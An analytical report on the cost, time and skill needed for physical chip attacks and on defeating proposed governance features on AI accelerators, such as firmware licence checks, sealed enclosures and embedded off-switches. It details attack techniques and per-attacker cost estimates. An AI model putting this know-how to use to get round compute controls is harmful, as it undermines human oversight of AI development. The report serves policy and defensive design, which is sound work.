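On a large die, much of the work lies in finding the target. Saß, Seifert and colleagues (2023), in *Modulation to the Rescue*, calculated how long it would take to search an unfamiliar chip with a laser, testing one spot after another for a useful fault. If W and H are the width and height of the die, s the distance between spots, n the number of attempts at each spot, a the time per attempt and c the number of combinations of other settings, then

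t = (W × H / s²) × n × a × c

Their example was an Intel H610 chipset, the companion chip to Intel's 12th-generation processors, with a die of 8 by 12 millimetres. Covering the die with spots 1 micrometre apart gives 96 million positions. Trying each position once for a tenth of a second, with one combination of settings, would take 111 days. On the same assumptions, a die of 800 square millimetres would take about two and a half years. A real search would take longer because it would try many settings.

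The team narrowed the search by varying one of the chip's supply voltages at a time. Only the circuits on that supply responded, and a heat camera or laser microscope could show where they were. Depending on the supply, this reduced the area to search by around 90 to 98 per cent. The same reduction would cut the search of the 800-square-millimetre die to between 19 and 93 days.

Whether the method would work as well on an accelerator depends on how the designer divides the power supplies. The H610 has 12 separate supplies, and the team had to build its own circuit board to control them individually. If an accelerator's security circuits shared a supply with most of its other logic, the method would rule out little of the die. A separate supply would make them easier to find, but designers have good reasons to isolate such circuits.

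Die size matters much less for needles and ion beams once the attacker knows where to aim them. An attacker who has found the right spot on one accelerator can use the same position on every chip of that design. O'Gara and colleagues add that large, complex chips make it harder for a defender to discover a malicious change.

### Does a smaller process make a chip safe?

The table summarises how each feature affects the four techniques. An effect is marked "measured" if researchers published a result on a real chip, "reported" if practitioners stated it without detailed public data, and "inferred" if it follows from how the technique works.

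| Feature | Optical probing | Ion-beam edits | Microprobing | Delayering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finer wires, more layers | Attack at 28 nm, fault-finding at 10 nm (measured) | Possible at 22 nm (reported); little margin on the finest wires (inferred) | Possible below 65 nm (reported); finest wires need added contacts (inferred) | Uneven surface after thinning (measured); more ruined samples (inferred) |
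| FinFETs | Works at 10 nm (measured) | Little change (inferred) | Little change (inferred) | A few published studies (measured) |
| Gate-all-around transistors | Weaker signal (inferred) | Less room from the back (inferred) | Little change (inferred) | Finer details to photograph (inferred) |
| Power wiring on the back | View largely blocked (inferred) | Harder from both sides (inferred) | Harder from both sides (inferred) | More layers, but no basic obstacle (inferred) |
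| Dies side by side | Back still accessible (inferred) | Little change (inferred) | Little change (inferred) | Little change (inferred) |
| Stacked dies | Lower die hidden (inferred) | Lower die hard to reach (inferred) | Lower die hard to reach (inferred) | Extra copies needed (inferred) |
| Very large die | Search area cut by 90 to 98% on an Intel chipset (measured) | Little change once the target is known (inferred) | Little change once the target is known (inferred) | Years for the finest layer with one microscope (inferred) |

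Small features don't necessarily protect a chip from optical attack. As early as 2017, Tajik and colleagues attacked a 28-nanometre chip at a resolution about 35 times coarser than its process name. As features shrink further, the optical spot eventually covers too many independent circuits for the attacker to separate their signals. When this happens depends on the size of the particular circuit, so the process name alone isn't enough to tell whether an attack will work.

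Chipmakers have a strong commercial reason to keep probing possible, because a new process produces many faulty chips at first and engineers need to find out why. According to Krachenfels and colleagues, visible light can provide the higher resolution needed for processes below 10 nanometres. Since silicon absorbs visible light within a few micrometres, someone first has to grind the back of the chip almost down to the transistors without breaking it. The attacker loses the main advantage of the 2017 attack, which required no preparation. A microscope at $300 an hour is also of little use to a criminal if the laboratory lacks the newest lenses or the skill to thin a working chip.

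The manufacturer has further advantages over an attacker who rents a microscope. Its engineers know the layout, can put the chip into test modes, can compare what they see with a simulation of the design, and have plenty of faulty chips to practise on. Their success with a new process would show that probing it is physically possible, but an outsider would still have to find the circuit and work out what its signals mean. A state that had stolen the design files would have much less of that work to do.

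## What the cases cost in money, time and people

Stolen design files would mainly save an attacker time. Published accounts record time more often than any other resource. They give prices less consistently, and few give the number of chips destroyed in the process.

In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) used a laser during an internship at Ledger to attack the A4, the revision of the RP2350 that had blocked the earlier fault attacks. Transistors give off faint infrared light when they switch. Plin photographed the chip for about 55 hours in total while it changed different bits of the register that controls debugging, then compared the pictures. This narrowed the laser scan to about 0.006 per cent of the chip's logic area. Laser pulses there switched debugging back on, even with the glitch detectors at their highest sensitivity, and Plin read out a 128-bit test secret.

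| Target and node | Attacker | Instruments | First-time cost | Repeat cost | Samples | Chip survived? | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium II microcode, 250 and 350 nm | Bosch, hobbyist | Microscope from borrowed and scrap parts | Over six months | Little, once he had a software route | No figure | No | His own account |
| Pay-television cards, mostly 500 to 1,000 nm | Engineers hired by Canadian dealers | Probably needles and a microscope | About $50,000 | A blank card | No figure | No figure | Former pirates, in the press |
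| Infineon SLE 66, below 250 nm | Tarnovsky, one specialist | Ion beam, needles | 6 to 9 months, about $200,000 | 6 to 7 hours, about $2,450 | "Many" | Yes | Press reports that disagree |
| FPGA, 28 nm | Tajik and colleagues, university | Optical probing microscope | Under 10 working days, up to $24,000 | 43 minutes, about $215 | No figure | Yes | Team's estimate, later rental price |
| AMD Epyc, three generations | Buhren and colleagues, university | Voltage-fault parts, tens of euros | No total | 13.5 to 46.5 minutes | No figure | Yes | Measured |
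| MediaTek phone chip, 4 nm | Ledger Donjon | Electromagnetic pulses | About 3 months | 2 to 17 minutes | No figure | Yes | Measured success rate |
| Tangem card, node not given | Ledger Donjon | Laser, about $250,000 | "A long time" | About 2 hours | Some cards lost | Yes | Report by a competitor |
| RP2350 A2, 40 nm, cheap faults | Cullen and Courdesses, separately | About $1,000 or less each | Under 5 months | No figure | No figure | Yes | Keysight's estimate |
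| RP2350 antifuses, 40 nm | Zonenberg and colleagues, five people | Rented ion beam | 1 to 2 weeks, $8,000 to $48,000 | 1 to 2 days, $1,600 to $9,600 | One target, plus test chips | No | Team's estimate, real rental prices |
| RP2350 A4, 40 nm | Plin | Emission microscope and laser, about $250,000 | No total | No figure | One | Yes | Own paper, one chip |
| Four test chips, 90 to 28 nm, one layer each | Puschner and colleagues, with German police | Electron microscope | No figure | 23 to 53 hours a chip | No figure | No | Measured |

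Only the antifuse team gave its own figures for the first-time cost, the repeat cost and the rental price. IOActive's *Woot ’25* (2025) later gave a lower figure for repeating the work, one day's preparation plus a few hours on the ion beam. Four hours would cost $800 at the university rate.

The table has no row for a state laboratory because the leaked American documents don't give the cost, or even the outcome, of opening any particular chip. It also lists only successes, since people rarely publish what a failed attempt cost.

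Labour is the largest cost missing from these figures. Tarnovsky had earned $245,000 a year at NDS. At that rate, his six to nine months of work on the Infineon chip would have cost between $120,000 and $185,000, comparable with the $200,000 in the press reports. If all five members of IOActive's team worked full-time for two weeks at the same salary, their labour would add about $47,000, close to the highest estimate for renting the machine with an operator.

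### How smartcard evaluators score an attack

Laboratories that certify smartcards compare attacks with a points system called Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards. One reason for a special smartcard table, according to the French evaluation laboratory CESTI LETI, is that powerful attacks are "not necessarily" costly.

The values below come from a draft of version 2 of *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Since December 2025, ENISA's web page for *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) has listed a final version 2 as the applicable one.

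Evaluators score each attack once for finding it and once for repeating it on another chip, then add the two scores. The first score includes the work of developing the attack and demonstrating that it works. For the second, evaluators assume that a different person follows a step-by-step script.

| Factor | Points for finding | Points for repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour 0, a day 1, a week 2, a month 3; over a month 5, over four months 6 | 0, 3, 4, 6; 8, 10 |
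| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 2, expert 5, experts in several fields 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, under a confidentiality agreement 2, limited to certain teams 4, need-to-know teams only 6, a few individuals 9 | 0, 2, 3, 5, not practical |
| Samples | Under 10 chips 0, under 30 1, under 100 2, over 100 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Equipment | None 0, standard (up to €10,000) 1, specialised (up to €200,000) 3, bespoke (above that) 5, several bespoke types 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
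| Special test samples | Public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 5, critical 9 | Not counted |

Special test samples are chips that run the evaluator's own test software or hold secrets the evaluator already knows. The equipment prices are purchase prices for the machines, not the cost of an attack.

A chip whose easiest known attack scores 15 points or less gets no rating. A chip counts as resistant to attackers of basic potential from 16 points, enhanced-basic from 21, moderate from 25 and high from 31. A week's work adds more points if it is needed to repeat an attack than if it is needed to find one, so a defence that delays every attacker raises the score more than one that delays only the first. If the first attack reveals a master key that every unit shares, repeating the attack adds no points.

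### Two attacks on the RP2350, scored

Nobody has published an official score for either of these attacks. The points below apply ENISA's tables to the published figures.

| Factor | Antifuse readout: finding | Antifuse readout: repeating | A4 laser attack: finding | A4 laser attack: repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 4 | 5 (assumed) | 4 (assumed) |
| Expertise | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
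| Samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Special test samples | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Subtotal | 13 | 14 | 15 | 10 |
| **Total** | **27** | | **25** | |

Both attacks fall in the moderate band. Both teams used public information and chips that anyone can buy and program, so knowledge and test samples add no points. An ion beam costs more than €200,000, so it counts as bespoke equipment. ENISA also treats ion beam operators as experts even when the attack is well established, which keeps the score for repeating the attack high.

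Plin needed two different benches to find the weak spot, a combination ENISA counts as bespoke equipment, but only the laser to exploit it. ENISA classes even a high-end laser workstation as specialised, although Plin's $250,000 setup is near the price limit for that class. Plin does not say how long the project took. The score is based on an assumed time of more than a month to find the attack, and on the time and expertise in ENISA's own example of a simple laser attack for repeating it.

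The results depend heavily on such choices. If Plin needed less than a month, the total drops to 23, in the enhanced-basic band. ENISA lets evaluators consider that attackers can rent an ion beam. If they class it as specialised for that reason, the antifuse readout also drops to 23. If every device shares the key, the antifuse readout scores 13 and the chip gets no rating. But ENISA says an attack with bespoke equipment should lead to at least a moderate rating, so evaluators would have to decide which rule applies.

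The system has gaps for other kinds of chip. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, O’Donoghue (2026), who chairs a group on attack methods at this industry standards body, objects that the system focuses heavily on smartcards, which often share keys. He says people use it for purposes nobody intended because there are few alternatives. He also says remote attacks matter much more than physical ones for most connected devices, though this last objection has less force for a governance feature, whose attacker may be its owner.

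Evaluators award points for samples based on how many chips the attacker needs, regardless of their price. Ninety-nine ruined RP2350s cost about $109 and 99 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost almost $3 million, but both earn two points in the finding phase. Evaluators also don't award points for keeping the chip working afterwards.

### Development and repetition

In every case with figures for both, finding an attack took far longer than repeating it, but the ratio varies. If Tarnovsky worked full-time, his six months were roughly 150 times as long as a repeat. The FPGA team's ten days were about 110 times as long as the 43 minutes of recording. For the antifuses the ratio is about five, because the attacker has to strip every chip by hand before reading it. Physical preparation therefore limits how quickly an attack can be repeated, and a designer gains more by forcing attackers to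 do it than by only making the weakness harder to find.

Skorobogatov (2011), in *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance*, compared several ways of extracting one encryption key from a 130-nanometre FPGA. Each attack took between a week and a month to develop. After that, extracting the key took a day with an ion beam and needles, the most expensive equipment, and also a day with cheap, ordinary power measurements. It took an hour using laser faults, and a second or less with a specialised power sensor that he was promoting in the same talk.

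Khan (2020), in *Microcontroller Readback Protection*, estimates that an experienced researcher needs weeks or months to find a weakness in a chip's debugging functions and develop the attack. Repeating the attack takes seconds or minutes with equipment that costs less than $100.

The hobbyist at Bits and Bytes Security repeated Cullen's attack with different hardware and found that a script does not always transfer easily. ENISA assumes that the first attacker shares everything, but calls this a worst case because rival criminal groups may not cooperate.

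### Whether the chip has to survive

Destroying chips is a minor expense for someone who wants a design or a key shared by many chips, but if each chip holds its own key, a mistake during stripping loses that key for good. Someone who wants to keep using the chip can't use delayering or the antifuse readout, because both destroy it.

All the rows marked "yes" in the comparison table involve faults, light, or small local edits. "Survived" means only that the chip ran long enough for the attack. None of the published accounts includes a test of whether an opened chip still works months later.

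### Which resource is scarcest

Equipment is less of a barrier than its purchase price suggests, because attackers can rent it. Renting an ion beam at $200 an hour costs less than buying one for, say, $400,000 unless the attacker uses it for 2,000 hours or more, about a working year. None of the rental estimates in the comparison table comes close to that. Keysight also sees Courdesses's home-built laser as one of several low-cost systems now appearing.

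Skilled people are harder to find. ENISA notes that only a few experienced experts operate bespoke equipment, and that customers often hire the operator together with the machine. A hired operator can aim the beam, but the attacker still has to know which part of the chip to look at and what the result means. In the published attacks, one person or a small team did most of the work. Several of these people had attacked similar chips before, and money alone would not quickly give a new attacker experience like Tarnovsky's.

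Raspberry Pi's second contest, which called for fairly ordinary measuring equipment, also suggests that tools are not enough. *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026) reports that the organisers confirmed in September 2026 that nobody had won. The paper, written by contestants, presents its own key-extraction results as unendorsed and describes one of the conditions for winning as unclear. The contest is therefore imperfect evidence, but it lasted well over a year without a confirmed winner.

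Inside knowledge is rarer still. In ENISA's table, information that only a few people hold scores nine points in the finding phase, more than several bespoke machines do. None of the attacks on the RP2350 needed inside knowledge, partly because Raspberry Pi had published so much. On an undocumented chip, an attacker without inside knowledge needs more time and skill, so skilled people with months to spare are usually the scarcest resource. Samples are scarcer than people only when the target is unique or very expensive.

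### Where the price of equipment still decides

The opposite view is that to do serious work on a modern chip, attackers need the multi-million-dollar equipment that Karadağ and colleagues describe. ENISA adds that manufacturers control most of the second-hand market for such tools, which limits what outsiders can buy.

Renting microscopes no longer saves money when the job is to recover a complete design below about 28 nanometres, because the work can take years. At $200 an hour, the 5.9 years of beam time for the finest layer of a large accelerator would cost about $10 million, and anyone who can pay that would do better to buy the machines.

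It is probably also right about editing the finest wires on leading-edge chips, because a university that rents out an ion beam may not have the newest model.

The price of equipment matters much less for inducing faults and for reading small numbers of stored bits. The 4-nanometre MediaTek chip failed under electromagnetic pulses, which take equipment costing thousands of euros rather than millions. Renting an ion beam to read the 40-nanometre antifuses was affordable, but nobody has published a comparable readout on a leading-edge chip.

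Chips with stronger fault protection fall between these extremes. The lasers used on the Tangem card and the revised RP2350 cost about $250,000, which would stop most hobbyists. Jung Kwak, the satellite-receiver seller, could easily have afforded one. No one has published a cheap version of Plin's attack, and the two sensitive spots were less than 2 micrometres apart, so a home-built laser might not be precise enough.

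The equipment also gets cheaper over time. A chip that only the newest machines can edit when it goes on sale may still be in use when those machines are sold second-hand.

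## What it would take to defeat governance features on AI accelerators

No one seems to have published an estimate of what it would cost to defeat a governance feature on an AI accelerator, mainly because the strongest features exist only as proposals. An estimate therefore has to be based on the proposed designs and the measured costs of attacking other chips.

### Three proposals and the attackers they assume

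A licence check in firmware is the proposal that could arrive soonest. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an accelerator that keeps working only if its manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews its licence. Chips that already refuse unsigned firmware could receive the check as an update. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a RAND version in which an accelerator with an expired licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Because the check relies on whatever protection the chip already has, it is suited to stopping attackers who will not tamper with the hardware.

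Petrie and Aarne mainly write about a stronger design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). A small guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules. A sealed enclosure protects the hardware from tampering.

One analysis considers several attackers. A company under domestic regulation would have to hide the attack from whistleblowers, so it could involve only a few trusted employees. A state secretly breaking a treaty might assign hundreds of specialists, and one breaking it openly might assign thousands. The analysis accepts a tamper-evident enclosure as sufficient against attackers who fear discovery. Against a state that no longer fears discovery, it calls for an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker gets through.

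*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the die. Each block controls a simple but essential piece of the chip's logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. The block generates a random number, and the licence issuer signs a licence valid only for that number. With a valid licence, the block allows a certain amount of computing and stops its piece of logic when the allowance runs out. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers up.

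A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Ansari thinks this budget is tight once designers add glitch detectors and protection against power measurements. Petrie mainly wants to resist a secret non-state project with about $1 billion. His more ambitious goal is to resist a state that attacks its chips openly. He wants to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so the design could succeed even if someone unlocked a few.

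Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors who want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence logic. Well-resourced non-state groups could attack the hardware, but only selectively. States with failure-analysis laboratories could edit circuits and reverse engineer whole designs. The tiers leave out hobbyists, who have little use for an unlocked accelerator but might publish a method that others use.

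### What exists in late 2026

Current accelerators have some of the parts that governance features need. Nvidia's H100 has keys fused into the chip, checks its firmware's signature at startup, can sign reports about its configuration and counts its own operations. Nvidia built these features for cloud customers who share hardware, and Ansari cites RAND's warning that they do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack. He considers FlexHEG and embedded off-switches technically plausible but says neither has a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne, however, mention one FlexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power consumption from outside.

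Nvidia has begun to track where its chips are. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November the company said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but it has not said what happens to customers who refuse.

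American law did not yet require any such feature at the start of December 2026. The main bill, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 26 March, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

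The Chip Security Act may not change the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who has no legal experience, notes that predictable audits would let the owner move things beforehand. The basic requirement would take effect up to a year after the act became law. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, and the Commerce Department could decide not to require them.

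The same version would require companies to report evidence of tampering, as would an earlier draft from the House Rules Committee (2025). The quoted passages do not set a standard for how well a chip must resist tampering.

Features built into the silicon would take longer to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with integrated FlexHEG hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. The first licence checks would therefore probably be in firmware, the cheapest of the three designs to defeat.

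### The cost of one usable chip

Divided by the number of working chips, n, the formula for the total cost of an attack gives an average cost per chip of

F/n + R/y + P × (1 − y)/y

where F is again the first-time cost, R the repeat cost, y the yield and P the price of a chip. The formula leaves out the price of the chips that survive, because the owner of a restricted accelerator has already paid for it.

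Suppose that F is $5 million, R is $6,000 and P is $30,000. No published attack on an accelerator gives these values, but the first two are reasonable given work on other chips. Five million dollars would pay for 100 ruined accelerators and eight years of work at Christopher Tarnovsky's final NDS salary. Six thousand dollars would pay for ten hours on an ion beam with an operator, at the top of Keysight's price range. Tarnovsky needed six or seven hours for each additional Infineon chip. The $30,000 price is an assumption, and there is no published yield for editing a chip of this kind.

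The table shows the cost of each usable chip when the attacker wants 1,000. A machine-day is one instrument running for 24 hours.

| Yield | Development | Machine and operator | Ruined chips | Total per usable chip | Machine-days for 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $5,000 | $6,667 | $3,333 | $15,000 | 463 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | $47,000 | 833 |
| 10% | $5,000 | $60,000 | $270,000 | $335,000 | 4,167 |

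If the attack succeeds on 90 per cent of chips, unlocking one costs half its price. If it succeeds on only 50 per cent, unlocking one costs more than buying a new chip, so the attack makes sense only for someone who cannot buy unrestricted ones. A defender who can't stop the attack may therefore gain more by ensuring that mistakes destroy the chip than by slowing each attempt.

The yield should also account for chips that fail later. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about nine times a day. If edited chips had an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each day, a cluster of that size would lose another 16 chips a day.

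The number of chips an attacker needs depends on the goal. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say that taking a powerful model out of a protected system might require only one compromised device. Breaking rules on how developers deploy or fine-tune models could start with a few chips, while breaking rules on training would take a large number. With the same assumptions, the totals are:

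| Usable chips | Total at 90% yield | Total at 50% yield | Machine time at 90% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.01 million | $5.04 million | Under a day |
| 100 | $6 million | $9.2 million | 46 days |
| 10,000 | $105 million | $425 million | 13 years |
| 100,000 | About $1 billion | $4.2 billion | 127 years |

The 127 years of machine time covers the repeated work but not the development. A laboratory with 50 machines could finish the repeated work in about two and a half years.

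### A licence check in firmware

The figures above are for an attack that requires physical changes to each die. A firmware check could be much cheaper to defeat, because faults induced with inexpensive equipment have already broken secure boot on server processors and phone chips, usually without damaging the hardware.

Suppose that development costs $1 million, the budget RAND gives its middle level of attacker. If each further chip takes $200 of parts and labour, and one chip in 50 dies from handling, 1,000 unlocked chips cost

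$1,000 + $204 + $612 ≈ $1,816 each

Most of this cost is development. The two per cent of chips that are ruined cost three times as much as the work on the chips. No scarce machine limits the pace. If each chip took an hour, ten work benches could process 1,000 chips in a few weeks of ordinary working hours.

The $1 million estimate for development could be far too low for a well-designed accelerator, since the Xbox One's boot ROM withstood public attacks for about 12 years. But even if development cost $20 million, the cost per chip would fall to about $1,000 once the attacker had unlocked 100,000 chips. Strong fault protection would therefore deter someone who wants a few hundred chips much more than someone who owns a large cluster.

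A software flaw would be even cheaper to exploit, because the exploit can be copied to other chips for almost nothing. Petrie and Aarne therefore require FlexHEG to resist non-invasive attacks, which scale easily, but require only that it either resist invasive attacks or show evidence of them. A manufacturer can fix a software flaw with an update, but an owner who wants to break the rules has no reason to install it.

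### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The repeat cost and yield of attacks on a sealed accelerator are unknown. The nearest commercial products are modules that protect encryption keys. Petrie and Aarne count four on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, that have the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers did extract a key from an older IBM module. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures but that the cost per device is hard to estimate. O'Gara and colleagues consider it an open research problem to protect hardware against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers.

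An accelerator is harder to seal than a key module because it gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. The enclosure must either fit in a thin layer between the chip and its cooler or let air or liquid pass through its walls. Existing modules are therefore only a rough guide to how well a sealed accelerator would resist tampering.

The formula shows what a designer should aim for. If one enclosure holds k accelerators and a failed attempt destroys them all, the cost per usable chip becomes

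F/n + R/(k × y) + P × (1 − y)/y

A larger enclosure spreads the cost of each attempt over more chips but does not reduce the cost of ruined chips. One tray of Nvidia's NVL72 system holds four accelerators. If each repeat attempt costs $6,000 and the yield is 50 per cent, sealing the whole tray instead of a single chip cuts the attacker's machine costs from $12,000 to $3,000 per usable chip, but ruined chips still add $30,000. Self-destruction at the first sign of tampering is therefore a stronger deterrent than an enclosure that only takes longer to open.

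The defender, however, has to pay for protection on every chip. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that buyers would accept a price increase of 1 to 2 per cent ordinarily and 5 per cent if regulations required it. For a $30,000 accelerator, 5 per cent is $1,500, or $150 million across 100,000 accelerators. A false alarm in such an enclosure would also cost an honest owner $30,000, or $120,000 for a tray.

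### Ten thousand edits on one chip

Petrie's off-switches would force a physical attacker to repeat the work thousands of times on each chip. If disabling one block took ten minutes on an ion beam, 10,000 blocks would take

10,000 × 10 minutes = 100,000 minutes ≈ 69 days

of uninterrupted work. At the university rate of $200 an hour, this comes to $333,000 per chip, 11 times the chip's assumed price.

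Petrie gives no time per edit, so the ten minutes is an assumption. His introduction says an attacker must defeat every block, but he later says a majority, which would halve the time to 35 days. One of his calculations assumes only 1,000 blocks per chip, in which case defeating all of them would take about seven days and cost about $33,000. The number of blocks is therefore the designer's most valuable choice, since each one takes up so little space.

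Owning the machines makes the attack much cheaper. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that accelerators remain useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation appears, so an attacker might plan on three years. An ion beam that costs $400,000 to buy and $50,000 a year to run could process about 16 chips in that time, at about $35,000 per chip. For 10,000 chips the attacker would need about 630 machines, which would cost about $350 million to buy and run. That is more than the $300 million the chips cost, but within the budget of Petrie's $1 billion project.

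Finding enough specialists would be harder than finding the money. Running 630 machines day and night with one operator at each would take roughly 2,500 specialists, while RAND assumes about 1,000 people for a state's top-priority operation. Automation could reduce the number, since every chip of a given design has its blocks in the same places.

Even with enough machines and operators, the attacker would have to make almost no mistakes. If each edit has a probability e of ruining the chip, the share of chips that survive 10,000 edits is

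(1 − e)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

| Chance that one edit ruins the chip | Share of chips that survive | Cost of ruined chips per usable chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | About $3,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | About $52,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | About $660 million |

An operator who ruined one chip per thousand edits would be excellent at ordinary circuit editing, but would still lose about 22,000 accelerators for each one unlocked. Petrie's design makes the edits harder by placing the security transistors beside the logic they control. Many common ion beams cannot resolve the features of chips below 7 nanometres, although a state would have access to better ones.

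The blocks provide much less protection if one flaw affects them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on one chip, including some that use no cryptography. An attacker might also look for computing paths that no block controls, so the designers would have to check the layout to rule them out.

### Are large-scale attacks economically implausible?

Ansari claims that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". He gives no cost figures with the claim, and whether it holds depends on how many changes each chip needs.

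The claim is too strong for a feature that an attacker can defeat in ten hours on one machine. Unlocking 5,000 chips at a yield of 90 per cent would cost about $55 million and take a little over six machine-years. RAND's top-level state operation, with up to $1 billion, could unlock nearly 100,000 chips at that yield, about as many as a frontier developer trains on, or nearly 24,000 at a yield of 50 per cent. A state that already has the laboratories and staff might spend less.

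Editing that many chips would not be worth the cost to a state that could buy unrestricted ones. But a governance feature matters most when the state can't, and its alternatives are then to build a chip industry or do without the computing power. Compared with those, a state would probably find even $47,000 per chip acceptable.

Ansari is probably right about chips with thousands of separate off-switches. A state might process 100 chips in a year with 19 machines, if its operators made very few mistakes. Processing ten thousand would require an operation far larger than any in a published case, and a success rate per edit that no one has reported. Ansari's claim is therefore a reason to distribute a feature across the die, but not to rely on circuit editing being difficult in general.

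Ansari himself considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states. A change secretly made to the design or during manufacturing would affect every chip, so compromising each additional chip would cost almost nothing. Aarne and Petrie propose photographing a sample of finished chips to look for such changes. The Bochum team found most of the changes in its own test, but the chips it used were far smaller and older than an accelerator.

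### One secret for every chip

The sums change if all the chips depend on one shared secret, as pay-television cards did. With the same $5 million for development and a yield of 50 per cent, extracting it from chips that do not have to survive would cost about

$5 million + $12,000 + $60,000 = $5.07 million

For 1,000 chips this is about $5,100 each instead of $47,000, and for 100,000 it is about $51.

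Petrie's design stores on the chip only the licence issuer's public key, which is no use to a thief. The matching private key is still a shared secret, kept off the chip, and anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences. Petrie therefore wants each use of the private key to need approval from several independent parties, and each batch of chips to have its own key. With 100 batches, a thief would need 100 keys to unlock the whole fleet, though a single theft could yield them all if the issuer stored them together.

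The version of FlexHEG in which damage to the enclosure destroys the key that decrypts the accelerator's firmware has a similar weakness. Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated attacker would need to get an unencrypted copy of the firmware only once, and that one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak it. A state might try to get the firmware this way before opening any chips.

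### The case for tamper evidence

Ansari wants governance hardware to make cheating more expensive than compliance for commercial and non-state attackers, and to leave evidence when a state cheats. He does not think it has to be tamper-proof. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states keep their nuclear commitments.

Sampling makes this cheaper than it sounds. Aarne and Petrie consider an attacker who slips n compromised chips past factory testing. If inspectors examine a share p of all the chips, the probability that they pick at least one compromised chip is

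1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Examining one chip in 1,000 would give a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered chips. The same arithmetic applies to inspections of installed chips. If inspectors recognised only half of the altered chips they examined, the chance would fall to 39 per cent, but it would still be more than 99 per cent for an attacker who had altered 10,000.

The probability of detection falls to 10 per cent for 100 altered chips and 0.1 per cent for a single chip, so sampling would rarely catch someone who needed only one device to steal a model. It would work best against large training clusters, where an attacker would need to alter the most chips.

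Tamper evidence fails for smuggled accelerators, though an audit could reveal that they are missing. It also fails if a state openly leaves a treaty, since the other parties would learn nothing new from evidence of tampering. Licence checks and off-switches are meant for these situations, so tamper evidence cannot replace tamper resistance in those features.

### The gap between attackers

The largest gap in the ability to defeat a firmware check is between hobbyists and everyone else. A hobbyist can afford the tools, but one accelerator costs three times the $10,000 budget that RAND assumes for a single capable person. Criminals would need perhaps $1 million, mostly for development, and could earn it back. If an unlocked accelerator sold for $10,000 more than a locked one, they would have to sell about 110 chips to recover a development cost of $1 million.

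A feature that needs physical work on each die, such as an enclosure, would be a barrier mainly to criminals. Even at a 90 per cent yield, the repeated work and ruined chips cost $10,000 per usable chip, which would use up the whole premium in that example. A state does not need to make a profit, but 10,000 chips would cost it between $105 million and $425 million, at least 100 times the criminal's assumed budget. With thousands of off-switches, states would need operators and yields that nobody has demonstrated, so money would no longer be the main barrier.

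The table gives the most likely result for each attacker, assuming no key has leaked and no factory has been compromised. Confidence is high if a tenfold error in the costs would not change the result, moderate if the result depends on an assumption supported by published attacks on other chips, and low if there is no comparable public case.

| Attacker and budget | Licence check in firmware | Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Thousands of off-switches |
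|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, up to $10,000 | One chip after months of work, if someone supplies the chip (low) | None (high) | None (high) |
| Criminal group, about $1 million | Hundreds of chips, if buyers pay enough for unlocked ones (moderate) | A few chips through hired specialists, at a loss (low) | None (high) |
| State, up to $1 billion | Whole clusters (high) | A few chips (moderate); thousands if the yield is good (low) | Perhaps dozens of chips (low); not thousands (moderate) |
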